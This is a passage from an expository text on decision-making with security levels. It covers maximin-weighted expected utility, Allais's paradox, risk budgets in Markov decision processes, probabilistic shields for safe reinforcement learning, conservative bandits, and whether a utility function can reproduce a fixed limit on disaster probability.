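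The example also limits Levi's explanation of Ellsberg's problem. X and Y resemble bets on black and on red from the unknown urn, and Z resembles a bet on the known urn with a slightly smaller prize. Someone who can choose any of the three and accepts the smaller prize to bet on the known urn violates Levi's rule but not Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

### Putting the worst outcome into the formula

The proposals so far give security a role only when the probabilities or the utilities are unsettled. In 1988 Gilboa and Jaffray independently proposed models in which an agent may care about the worst outcome even when it knows all the figures. Gilboa (1988), in *A Combination of Expected Utility and Maxmin Decision Criteria*, gives axioms for an agent who ranks options by some function

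V = F(expected utility, minimum utility)

that increases with both. The simplest function of this kind is a weighted average, with a weight a between 0 and 1 on the minimum:

V = (1 − a) × expected utility + a × minimum utility

In the opening example, A has an expected utility of 0.85 and a minimum of 0, B has 0.81 and 0.30, and C has 0.60 for both. Their values for different weights are:

| Weight a | A | B | C | Choice |
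|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.810 | 0.600 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.765 | 0.759 | 0.600 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.600 | B |
| 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.555 | 0.600 | C |

The agent switches from A to B where 0.85(1 − a) = 0.81(1 − a) + 0.30a, at a weight of about 0.118, and from B to C at about 0.412. A weight is easier to judge as an exchange rate. An agent with weight a will give up as much as a/(1 − a) units of expected utility for one more unit of guaranteed utility. The switch from A to B occurs at a rate of about 0.13, and the switch from B to C at 0.70. Unlike an agent with fixed thresholds, this agent will accept any reduction in the guarantee if the expected gain is large enough.

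Jaffray's formula is more flexible. Essid gives it for a lottery that yields outcomes cᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, where c₀ is the worst of them:

V = k(c₀) × [ p₁(u(c₁) − u(c₀)) + … + pₙ(u(cₙ) − u(c₀)) ] + v(c₀)

The term v(c₀) is the value of receiving the worst outcome for certain, and the sum is the average improvement on it. The multiplier k(c₀) sets how much that improvement counts. If k is always 1 − a and v is the same as u, the formula reduces to the weighted average. But k can vary with the worst outcome. A firm might give little weight to potential profits while bankruptcy is possible, and much more once it is sure to survive. Jaffray introduced the model in *Choice under risk and the security factor* (1988), which decides some choices by comparing security levels alone and uses the formula for the rest.

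Both models are consistent with Allais's choices. Let a million francs have a utility of 0.8 and let a, the weight on the minimum, be 0.05. Lottery 1 has a value of 0.8. Lottery 2 has a higher expected utility, 0.812, but its minimum is 0, so its value is 0.95 × 0.812 = 0.771 and the agent prefers lottery 1. Lotteries 3 and 4 have the same minimum, so the agent prefers lottery 4, whose expected utility is 0.10 compared with 0.088 for lottery 3. Any weight above about 0.015 gives the same preferences.

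The formula also makes an agent averse to risk even if it values money in direct proportion to the amount. With a = 0.1, an even chance of $0 or $100 is worth 0.9 × $50 = $45. Jaffray proves more generally that an agent who is risk-neutral among gambles with the same worst outcome is risk-averse overall. This can mislead an analyst who measures utilities by asking what sure amount is as good as a gamble. The analyst may take the answer of $45 to mean that each extra dollar is worth less to the agent than the last, when the answer is below $50 only because the agent gives extra weight to the worst outcome. Essid reports that several studies found distortions of this kind.

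### The axioms behind the formula

Jaffray obtains his model by restricting two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Essid later extended it to distributions with no worst outcome, such as a normal distribution of losses, and he states four axioms:

1. The agent can rank all the distributions consistently.
2. Independence holds only between distributions with the same security level. The agent's ranking of two such distributions must survive mixing both with a third. Preferences across two security levels must also survive when the agent mixes only distributions from the same level on each side.
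3. Continuity applies only to mixtures of distributions with the same security level.
4. The agent prefers a distribution that stochastically dominates another.

The second axiom no longer rules out Allais's choices. A sure million has a higher security level than the gamble that pays 5 million with probability 10/11, so an agent may prefer the sure million but reverse that preference after mixing both options with a large chance of winning nothing. Among options with the same security level, all the ordinary axioms still hold, so the agent ranks them by expected utility.

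The model does not explain every version of Allais's choices. Lotteries 3 and 4 have the same minimum, so the agent prefers lottery 4 only if 1 million has a utility below 10/11. Someone who would be almost as happy with 1 million as with 5 million should choose lottery 3, whatever weight they put on security.

Cohen (1992), in *Security level, potential level, expected utility*, adds the best outcome, or potential level, as another criterion. In such a model, Jaffray's k and v can depend on both the worst outcome and the best one. A simple case puts a weight b on the maximum:

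V = (1 − a − b) × expected utility + a × minimum utility + b × maximum utility

Suppose that a million has a utility of 0.95 and that a and b are both 0.1. Lottery 1 is worth 0.95 and lottery 2 about 0.856. Lottery 3 is worth 0.8 × 0.1045 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.179, and lottery 4 is worth 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.18. The agent narrowly prefers lottery 4, as most people do.

Potential can also cancel the effect of security. With a = 0.15 and no weight on the maximum, the agent in the opening example chooses B, which scores 0.734 to A's 0.723. If the agent also puts 0.15 on the maximum, A rises to 0.745 and B only to 0.740, so the agent switches back to A.

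### What the weight means when probabilities are doubtful

A weighted average of expected and minimum utility can look arbitrary, but it also follows from comparing lowest expected utilities. Suppose that an agent has one best estimate of the probabilities and trusts it with a weight of 1 − a. For the remaining share a, it has no idea and allows any distribution at all. The worst distribution for that share puts all of it on the option's worst state, so the lowest expected utility is

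(1 − a) × expected utility under the best estimate + a × minimum utility

This is the weighted average again. An agent that chooses B over A with a = 0.12 therefore behaves as if it allowed a 12 per cent chance that its probabilities were worthless. If it has far less doubt than that, it should either lower the weight or admit that it dislikes the worst outcome for some other reason. In Allais's problem the probabilities are given, so an agent that trusts them needs some other reason to put extra weight on the worst outcome.

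### Very small probabilities

Restricting continuity has the strange consequence that introducing a tiny risk can matter much more than increasing it. If a = 0.05 and a million francs has a utility of 0.8, receiving the money for certain has a value of 0.8, but adding a one in a billion chance of receiving nothing reduces that value to 0.76. Increasing the chance to one in a million then makes almost no difference.

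This can change a choice. In the opening example, suppose that state 3's probability falls from 0.05 to one in a billion and that state 1 gains the difference. A's expected utility rises to 0.90 and B's to about 0.838, while their minimums are still 0 and 0.30. With a = 0.2, B is worth 0.73 and A 0.72, so the agent chooses B. If the analyst deletes state 3 as impossible, the minimums rise to 0.60 for A and 0.80 for B. A is then worth 0.84 and B 0.83, so the agent switches to A.

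Some authors want a rule that responds to such events. *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000), which is about irreversible damage to the global environment, argues that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are insensitive to low-probability events. Its own axioms require sensitivity to both low- and high-probability events. They also lead to a weighted combination, here of expected utility and a criterion for avoiding improbable catastrophes.

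*Security and Potential Level Preferences with Thresholds* (2007) reports that experiments systematically contradict the models of Gilboa, Jaffray and Cohen when a bad or good outcome has a low probability. The paper suggests that an outcome affects a person's sense of security or potential only if its probability is above some threshold, and it provides axioms for a model with such thresholds. If the threshold were 0.001, the 0.01 chance of nothing in Allais's lottery 2 would count, but a one in a billion chance would not. This threshold resembles the one used in screening. The agent's valuation still jumps, but at a probability of 0.001 instead of zero.

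The jumps also cause difficulties in games. Zimper (2007), in *Strategic games with security and potential level players*, points out that these preferences require discontinuous utility functions. John Nash's proof that every finite game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium assumes continuous utility functions, so it does not cover players with these preferences.

These models share a larger practical problem with maximin. If A, B and C all have some remote chance of yielding 0, the formula ranks them by expected utility for any weight below 1. An agent who lists every remote danger therefore gets no extra protection from these models, even if one option is a thousand times more likely than another to end in ruin. To tell such options apart, the agent has to consider the probability of the worst outcome as well as its value.

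## Keeping to a security level over many decisions

A 0.01 probability of disaster may be tolerable once, but an agent that accepts it in every decision will probably suffer a disaster eventually. Over a hundred independent decisions, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. To keep that probability at 0.01, the agent has to limit the risk in each decision to about 0.0001.

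| Number of decisions | Chance of at least one disaster with a limit of 0.01 each | Limit per decision that keeps the total at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.99996 | 0.00001 |

The limits in the last column are almost exactly 0.01 divided by the number of decisions. Dividing is safe even if the decisions are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several disasters happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. But the resulting limits can be stricter than necessary. Suppose a hundred deliveries cross the same bridge, which has a 0.01 probability of a hidden fault that would make it collapse under the first lorry. If there is no other danger, the total risk is 0.01, not 0.63, and the drivers don't need a lower limit for each crossing.

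### Spreading an allowance over a plan

Dividing a total risk allowance equally among decisions often sacrifices expected utility. Suppose an agent with a total allowance of 0.01 can take one large risk of 0.008, which adds 0.40 to its expected utility, and 99 small risks of 0.0001, which add 0.001 each. With a limit of 0.0001 per decision, it can take only the small risks and gains 0.099. If it takes the large risk first, it has enough left for 20 small ones and gains 0.42.

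To spread its allowance in this way, the agent has to remember how much it has used. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) give an example with three steps, each of which can carry a 0.1 probability of disaster. The agent can avoid the risk at the first two steps but not at the third, and the limit on the total probability of disaster is 0.2. If the agent takes one of the optional risks, the total is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is within the limit. If it takes both, the total is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Whether the agent can take the risk at the second step therefore depends on whether it took the risk at the first, which it cannot tell from the second step alone.

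If an agent with an allowance of q takes a risk of p and survives, it has

(q − p) / (1 − p)

left. In the example, an agent that takes the first risk has 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111 left. This covers the unavoidable risk of 0.1 at the end, but not the 0.19 that the agent would face if it also took the second optional risk.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model for such plans is the *Markov decision process*. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move from one state to another, the probability of each move given the agent's action, and the probability of starting in each state. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as its position and remaining fuel. The agent can observe it, unlike the unknown state of the world in a one-off decision.

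A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and it may use everything that has happened so far. A *stationary* policy uses only the current state. The agent usually tries to maximise the expected value of

u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …

where uₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If this is the agent's only aim, some stationary policy without any randomising is optimal, because the current state contains everything relevant to future rewards. A security level changes this, and there are three main ways to add one.

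### Limiting the expected cost

In a *constrained* Markov decision process, each action also has a cost, and the expected discounted total of the costs must not exceed a limit D. The agent can find the best policy with a linear program. Its unknowns, y(x, a), are the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state x, with later times discounted. The agent chooses them to

maximise the sum of y(x, a) × reward(x, a) over all x and a

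subject to, for every state x,

[sum over a of y(x, a)] − γ × [sum over z and a of P(x | z, a) × y(z, a)] = p(x)

and

[sum over x and a of y(x, a) × cost(x, a)] ≤ D, with no y(x, a) below 0

Here p(x) is the probability of starting in x, and P(x | z, a) is the probability of moving to x after taking action a in state z. The first constraint requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the arrivals from other states. (The notes *Linear programming formulation* give the same program for minimising a cost, but with errors in the indices of this constraint.) In each state, the agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to its y.

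Suppose a courier makes the same trip every day and γ is 0.9. The fast route has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the slow route has a reward of 0.6 and no cost, and the cost limit D is 2.5. The discounted number of trips is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the courier can take the fast route for 2.5 of them. The solution is to take the fast route with probability 1/4 each day, for a total reward of 7. Always taking the slow route would give 6, and always taking the fast route would exceed the limit.

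Such problems typically involve randomising. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, show that, under some technical conditions, the linear program gives the optimum and a randomised stationary policy achieves it. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, also gives a linear program for policies that randomise only once, at the start. The courier could draw lots on the first day, with probability 1/4 of always taking the fast route and 3/4 of always taking the slow one. The expected cost is still 2.5, but with probability 1/4 the actual cost is 10, four times the limit.

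The constraint therefore limits only the average cost over runs. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that an expected budget does not make individual runs safe, and *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers such a budget insufficient for avoiding collisions, where one violation can be catastrophic. If the only cost is a cost of 1 for a disaster that ends the run, the expected cost without discounting is the probability of disaster. With discounting, later disasters count for less. If γ is 0.99, a disaster after a hundred steps counts as 0.37, so a limit of 0.01 on the expected discounted cost allows a disaster at that step with a probability of about 0.027.

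The linear program has one unknown for each combination of state and action, so it is practical for thousands of states but not for the far larger numbers in many learning problems. Systems that learn by trial and error usually approximate the solution instead, and the approximation errors can push even the expected cost above the limit.

### Limiting the probability of a bad state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, without discounting. Their method first calculates the lowest probability β(x) of reaching an unsafe state from each state x. For an unsafe state, β is 1. For any other state,

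β(x) = min over a of [ sum over x′ of P(x′ | x, a) × β(x′) ]

The usual way to solve this is to start every safe state at 0 and update the figures repeatedly. But stopping early gives figures that are too low, which would make the agent overconfident, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a procedure that gives upper limits.

They then add the agent's remaining allowance to the state. Whenever the agent acts, it chooses an allowance for each possible next state. The average of these allowances, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current allowance, and none may be below β for its state. For example, a ship with an allowance of 0.01 and an even chance of calm or rough seas can keep 0.01 for each, or 0 for calm seas and 0.02 for rough ones.

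Any policy that uses only this enlarged state stays within the original limit, and the best such policy is about as good as the best safe policy of any kind. A rare disaster calls for this kind of guarantee. But the agent must know in advance the probabilities that matter for safety, and the enlarged problem can take longer to learn.

Other methods track the cost the agent has actually incurred. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), the state includes the remaining budget, and the agent rules out any action that might leave too little budget to finish safely. This suits costs that build up gradually, such as wear on a machine. A fatal accident happens all at once, so an agent that takes many small risks of one needs to budget for their probabilities. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), in 2024 McMahan and Zhu studied limits that must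 hold with certainty at every step and showed that some of these problems are computationally hard.

### Preparing for the worst transition probabilities

Both of these formulations assume that the agent knows the probabilities of moving between states. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the agent has only a set of candidate probabilities, such as all those within 0.05 of the observed frequencies. It ranks policies by their lowest expected return across these candidates, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does for single options. If the true probabilities are among the candidates, the agent's expected return is at least this minimum. The guarantee covers only the expected return, so the rewards or a separate constraint must account for the probability of disaster.

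Grand-Clément shows that such an agent may need to remember its history. In his example, one of two actions always leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. After each visit, it returns to the start and chooses again. With γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy is to toss a coin every time, for an expected return of 2.37. An agent that tosses a coin only the first time, and then always takes the action that leads to the good state, has an expected return of 4.29.

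Computation is much easier if the uncertainty about each action in each state is separate, a condition called *rectangularity*. The agent can then work out the value v of each state by repeatedly applying

v(x) = max over a of [ min over the candidates for x and a of (expected reward + γ × expected v of the next state) ]

*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that policy iteration, a standard algorithm, is efficient for one such class of problems. But the simplification can discard useful knowledge. In Grand-Clément's example, the agent knows that one of the actions is good. If an analyst records only that each action could lead to either state, then in the worst case both actions lead to the bad state, and the guaranteed return falls from 4.29 to 0.

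Robust policies can also tie, as options do under maximin. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) breaks the tie in favour of policies that also do well when the probabilities are not the worst possible, with little extra computation. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) adds a constraint to the problem of uncertain probabilities. Many methods replace a constraint with a penalty on each unit of the constrained quantity, but this paper does not assume that the replacement gives the same optimum.

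### Staying within the limit while learning

A program that learns by trial and error may break its limit many times before it learns a safe policy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their method on this problem in simple simulated worlds. In one, the agent has to cross a bridge over lava on a 20-by-20 grid, and 4 per cent of its moves go in a random wrong direction. The table gives the settings, and its last column is calculated from them, assuming that every training episode runs to its full length and uses the whole allowance.

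| Environment | Limit on the probability of an unsafe state | Longest episode (steps) | Training steps | Expected unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.001 | 40 | 25,000 | 0.6 |
| Coloured bombs, small grid | 0.05 | 100 | 25,000 | 12.5 |
| Coloured bombs, large grid | 0.05 | 250 | 100,000 | 20 |
| Bridge crossing (each of two versions) | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 | 3.3 |
| Pac-Man | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 5 |

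Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that their program stayed safe throughout training in every environment and ended with nearly the highest possible reward in the bomb and bridge worlds. Two established methods for constrained learning also seemed to learn the limits, but neither earned a good reward in every environment. The new program learned more slowly than an unconstrained one, especially at the bridge, where the direct path is too dangerous.

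"Safe" here means that the probability of an unsafe state stayed within the limit in each episode. As the last column shows, the robot can still fall into the lava several times during training. These falls don't matter in a simulation, but an engineer who trains a real robot should set the limit for the whole training run and divide it among the episodes.

*ProSh* (2025) extends the approach to agents that do not know the safety probabilities in advance. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of the remaining danger, so the protection is least reliable early in training, and the theory covers only environments without chance events. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) aim for zero safety cost. Each update needs to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible reduction in cost, which leaves room to improve the reward. They prove that an idealised version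 ends with zero cost in finite problems, but the proof does not rule out violations before then. They report high safety and strong performance on simulated robot tasks.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* observes that methods for staying safe during training usually need strong assumptions, such as a known model or a safe controller to start from.

### Starting from a known safe policy

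An agent that already has a safe policy can use it to pay for experiments. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can never afford to fall more than 10 per cent behind the revenue of the current version. They model this as a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the action it chose. At every round t, the agent must satisfy

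total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × reward of the safe action

where α is 0.1 for the company.

Suppose that the safe action always pays 0.5, and that a trial of anything else may pay 0. The agent must have at least 0.45 × t after round t. If it makes its first trial in round t, it has earned 0.5 × (t − 1) by then, so the trial is permissible when

0.5(t − 1) ≥ 0.45t, so t ≥ 10

The agent enters round 10 with 4.5, exactly what it needs after that round. If the trial yields 0, the agent has to wait until round 20 to try again. If it yields 0.6, the agent has 5.1 and can try again immediately, since it needs only 4.95 after round 11. The surplus works like the credit an agent gains from an opponent's blunders, except that the agent builds it up by playing safe.

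Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, makes this calculation with estimates. In each round, it picks the action whose average reward could plausibly be the highest, then uses cautious estimates of the rewards to check whether trying that action could break the constraint. If it could, the algorithm takes the safe action instead. The constraint holds in every round with high probability, but it applies to the actions' average rewards, so the company's actual revenue could still fall below the limit through bad luck.

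This protection slows the algorithm at the start. An ordinary bandit algorithm's *regret*, its shortfall from always choosing the best action, grows roughly as √(nK) over n rounds with K alternatives to the safe action. Conservative UCB adds a term of about K/(αμ₀), where μ₀ is the safe action's average reward. Halving α therefore doubles the added term, but this term hardly grows with the number of rounds. A simpler algorithm, which takes the safe action until it has built up enough reward to cover all future experiments, multiplies the main term by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs in the worst case. In simulations with α = 0.1, a safe action worth 0.5 and a best action worth 0.6, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the unconstrained algorithm.

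Later work showed how much this depends on the problem being simple. After a failed experiment, a company can restore the old version of its website and earn the usual revenue the next day. A robot that has driven into a ditch cannot return to its safe policy as easily. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when actions change the agent's state, returning to the safe policy may not immediately rebuild the surplus, and no learning agent can guarantee that its actual rewards will never fall behind those of the safe policy. The bandit constraint also does not protect against ruin, because nine safe rounds can make up for a trial that earns nothing but not for one that bankrupts the company.

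### When information makes the agent worse off

An agent that reapplies its threshold after each new piece of information can do worse than one that learns nothing. Suppose a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, while the fallback pays 0.6 for certain. A result of 0 is unacceptable and s is 0.01, so the gamble just meets the threshold, and its expected payoff is 0.99.

Now suppose that the agent will first see a signal. One time in five, the signal raises the risk to 0.05, and otherwise it lowers the risk to 0. After a bad signal, the gamble fails the threshold and the agent takes the fallback, although the gamble still has an expected utility of 0.95. Its expected utility before the signal is

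0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92

The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.07 to avoid seeing the signal. An agent that only maximises expected utility never has a reason to do this, because it can always ignore a free signal.

The usual reply is that the agent should apply the threshold once, to complete plans, and then keep to the plan it has chosen:

| Plan | Expected utility | Probability of 0 |
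|---|---|---|
| Gamble whatever the signal | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Gamble only after a good signal | 0.92 | 0 |
| Gamble only after a bad signal | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Never gamble | 0.60 | 0 |

All four plans pass, and the agent chooses the first. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' terms, this plan assigns an allowance of 0 to the good signal and 0.05 to the bad one, which average to 0.01.

This solves the problem in theory, but the agent then has to gamble when it knows that the risk is 0.05. That may be reasonable if the agent bears the risk itself, but it is harder to defend to other people who bear it. If an inspector finds cracks in a dam, the owner can't reassure the town below by pointing out that most inspections find none. A plan also covers only the signals that the agent foresaw. If the agent learns something unexpected, its original estimate of 0.01 may have been wrong, and it has good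 reason to reconsider.

Deciding afresh can also make an agent too reckless. In another of Heck and colleagues' examples, the limit is 0.5 and the agent is equally likely to arrive at either of two places. Each place offers a safe action and one that leads to certain disaster. The limit allows a plan to include the dangerous action at one place but not at both. An agent that decides only on arrival could take the dangerous action wherever it arrives, reasoning that it would have taken the safe one at the other place. Disaster is then certain, even though each decision looks acceptable by itself.

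*Shields* are programs that block an agent's unsafe actions as it runs. Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, when the limit is strictly between 0 and 1, any shield that keeps every agent within it will sometimes interfere with an agent whose policy as a whole is safe. This happens because a shield has information only about the path the agent actually takes. They also prove that a shield that revises its permissions at every step can allow unsafe policies, even if each version of the shield is safe. Their own method revises the permissions only between episodes.

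### One choice at a time, or all of them together?

If many copies of a machine make the same kind of decision, someone has to choose whether a security level should apply to each decision or to all of them together. The philosopher Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the choice depends on whom the machine acts for. A self-driving car could act for its user, who will rarely face a dangerous choice on the road, or for the manufacturer or regulator, whose rules determine the choices of thousands of cars.

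In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and she finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But if someone has to decide a hundred such cases at once, the safe policy saves 100 people, while the risky one saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma thinks it would be unreasonable to insist on the safe policy in that situation.

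Her other case is a car that approaches a stumbling pedestrian. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Over 100,000 independent choices, staying in lane kills 300 people on average. Changing lanes kills 200 on average and has about a 0.7 per cent chance of killing more than 250.

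A security level can favour either action here. If each car may have at most a 0.0005 probability of killing two or more people, it has to stay in its lane. If the manufacturer instead requires at most a 0.01 probability of more than 250 deaths over all 100,000 choices, the cars have to change lanes, because staying would almost certainly lead to more than 250 deaths.

Thoma sees reasons on both sides. It seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only from the manufacturer's point of view. People also reasonably disagree about how much risk to take, which is a reason to let users choose their own settings. But designers do make thousands of choices at once, and cautious settings in each car would almost certainly lead to more deaths overall. She doesn't settle the question, but points out that designers who program machines to maximise an expected score have in effect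 already taken the manufacturer's point of view.

The argument from large numbers is weaker when the two options save nearly the same number of people on average. Thoma also considers a rescue with a 34 per cent chance of saving three people, which saves 1.02 people on average. Over a hundred such cases, the risky policy has nearly an even chance of saving fewer people than the safe one. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would take about 27,000 cases.

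Her argument also assumes that the outcomes are independent, which may not be true of cars that run the same software. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that all the cars misjudge the speed of approaching traffic, and that changing lanes then causes a fatal crash 1 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent. The expected number of deaths from changing lanes rises to 0.95 × 200 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 290, which is still below 300. But there is now a 5 per cent chance of about 2,000 deaths, and adding more cars with the same software does not reduce that chance. A manufacturer that considers all the choices together may therefore still want a security level.

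## Whether a utility function can do the same work

Defenders of expected utility argue that an agent doesn't need a security level. If a disaster matters more than its utility suggests, they argue, the agent should give it a lower utility. It will then avoid disasters exactly as much as it has reason to by maximising expected utility. Adding a security level would either change nothing or make the agent reject the option that is best by its own standards.

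In the opening example, A has an expected utility of 0.85 but a 0.05 probability of yielding 0.00. B has an expected utility of 0.81 and never yields less than 0.30, and C always yields 0.60. If the agent lowers the utility of A's worst consequence from 0 to −1 and changes nothing else, A's expected utility falls to 0.80, and the agent chooses B without needing a limit.

### What the axioms require

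The reply gets its force from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which derives utilities from the agent's own preferences among gambles. Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, set out four axioms for this purpose. In slightly adapted form, they are:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent finds at least one as good as the other. |
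| Transitivity | If a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. |
| Continuity | If b ranks between a and c, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between b and a gamble that gives a with probability p and c otherwise. |
| Independence | If the agent prefers a to b, or is indifferent between them, the same is true after it mixes each of them with c in the same proportions. |

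The agent must also treat a gamble whose prizes are gambles as a single gamble with the same overall probabilities.

Suppose that the best consequence has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, every other consequence is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the probability of the best in that gamble. B's 0.30 in state 3, for example, means that the agent is indifferent between that consequence and a 0.30 chance of the best one. By independence, the agent can replace each of B's consequences with the matching gamble without making B better or worse. B then offers only the best and the worst consequence, and the probability of the best is

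0.70 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.81

A reduces to a 0.85 chance of the best consequence in the same way. So an agent who accepts the axioms and these utilities but still chooses B is choosing a smaller chance of the best consequence and a larger chance of the worst.

### Risk aversion as a curve

Utilities found in this way already include the agent's caution. Daniel Bernoulli assumed that the value of an extra coin is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. As Hansson explains, this makes utility the logarithm of wealth, so utility rises more and more slowly as wealth grows.

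Suppose someone with this utility function has $100,000 and can take an even chance of winning or losing $50,000. The gamble leaves their expected wealth unchanged, but its expected utility equals that of having √(150,000 × 50,000), or about $86,600, for certain. They would therefore pay up to about $13,400 to avoid the gamble, an amount economists call the *risk premium*. Raising the stake to $90,000 more than quadruples the premium, to about $56,400, even though the stake has less than doubled. This is because the larger loss would bring the person close to ruin, where the utility curve is steep.

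The curve can also bend the other way. Ekenberg and colleagues describe someone who will die without an expensive medical treatment and spends their last money on a lottery ticket that might pay for it. They suggest that most rational people would do the same, even though the ticket costs more than its expected winnings. But they doubt that a utility function can express every attitude to risk. It cannot, for example, express a fixed limit on the probability of disaster.

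### Why no utility function reproduces a fixed limit

Suppose that an agent can have a middling outcome m for certain, or a gamble that yields a bad outcome b with probability p and a good outcome g otherwise. Only b is unacceptable. An agent who maximises expected utility takes the gamble when p is small and switches to the sure outcome when p reaches

p* = [u(g) − u(m)] / [u(g) − u(b)]

This switching probability rises as the good outcome gets better. The table compares this agent with one who screens options with s = 0.01, for u(b) = 0 and u(m) = 0.60.

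| Utility of the good outcome | Utility maximiser switches at | Threshold agent switches at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.016 | 0.01 |
| 0.65 | 0.077 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

(If the good outcome were worth less than about 0.606, the gamble would have the lower expected utility even at p = 0.01, and the threshold agent would switch earlier.)

Suppose that some utility function led to the same choices as a limit s between 0 and 1. Take two good outcomes, g₁ and a better one, g₂, both good enough for the threshold agent to take the gamble when p = s. This agent switches at s in both cases, so the utility function must give the same p* for both. According to the formula, that happens only if u(g₁) = u(g₂) or u(m) = u(b). But when there is no risk, the threshold agent prefers g₂ to g₁ and m to b, so neither equation can be true, and no such utility function exists.

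A very low utility for the disaster can match the limit in one gamble, but not in others. If u(b) is −39, the agent switches at a disaster probability of 0.01 when the good outcome is worth 1, 0.005 when it is worth 0.80, and 0.034 when it is worth 2.

Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, credits the economist Karl Borch with observing that no utility function can represent a fixed limit on the probability of ruin. Arzac explains that under such a limit, no gain in expected wealth can compensate for even a small increase in that probability above the limit, which contradicts both the continuity and independence axioms.

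To see the conflict with continuity, suppose option D yields 0.86 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise. With s = 0.01, D is just within the limit, and the agent prefers it to B because its expected utility is about 0.85. The agent also prefers B to certain disaster, so continuity requires some mixture of D and certain disaster to be exactly as good as B. No such mixture exists, because D alone is better than B, and any further chance of disaster puts it over the limit and makes it worse than B.

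The agent chooses C over A, because A fails. But if the choice is instead between a 10 per cent chance of A and a 10 per cent chance of C, with B otherwise, the agent prefers the mixture with A, which conflicts with independence. That mixture has only a 0.005 probability of disaster, so it passes, and its expected utility is 0.814, compared with 0.789 for the mixture with C.

The proof assumes that utility depends only on the outcome. An agent could instead treat "disaster after taking a risk above 0.01" as a different consequence from other disasters, and give a very low utility to everything that follows from breaking the limit. This would reproduce the threshold exactly. But the same outcome would then have different utilities depending on which option led to it, and the axioms would hardly restrict the agent's choices.

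### How close a penalty comes

Arzac studies the utility function that most resembles a limit. He uses a result by Harry Markowitz about investors who care only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin. If such an investor accepts the axioms, the investor must maximise

expected wealth − k × probability of ruin

for some fixed penalty k. Above the survival level, utility is simply wealth, and below it, utility is wealth minus k.

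An investor with this function who starts above the survival level refuses every fair bet that could end in ruin, but puts at least a little money into any investment with a positive expected return. An investor who starts below that level seeks risk, which Markowitz considered a limitation of the function. Arzac replies that taking risks can make sense for people trying to reach a minimum standard of living, and he cites research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors.

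In the opening example, with r = 0.20, the penalty lowers A's score to 0.85 − 0.05k and leaves B at 0.81 and C at 0.60. The next table lists the penalties that lead to the same choice as a limit of 0.01.

| Available options | Threshold agent chooses | Penalties that give the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | above 0.8 |
| A and C | C | above 5 |
| B and D | D | below about 4.1 |

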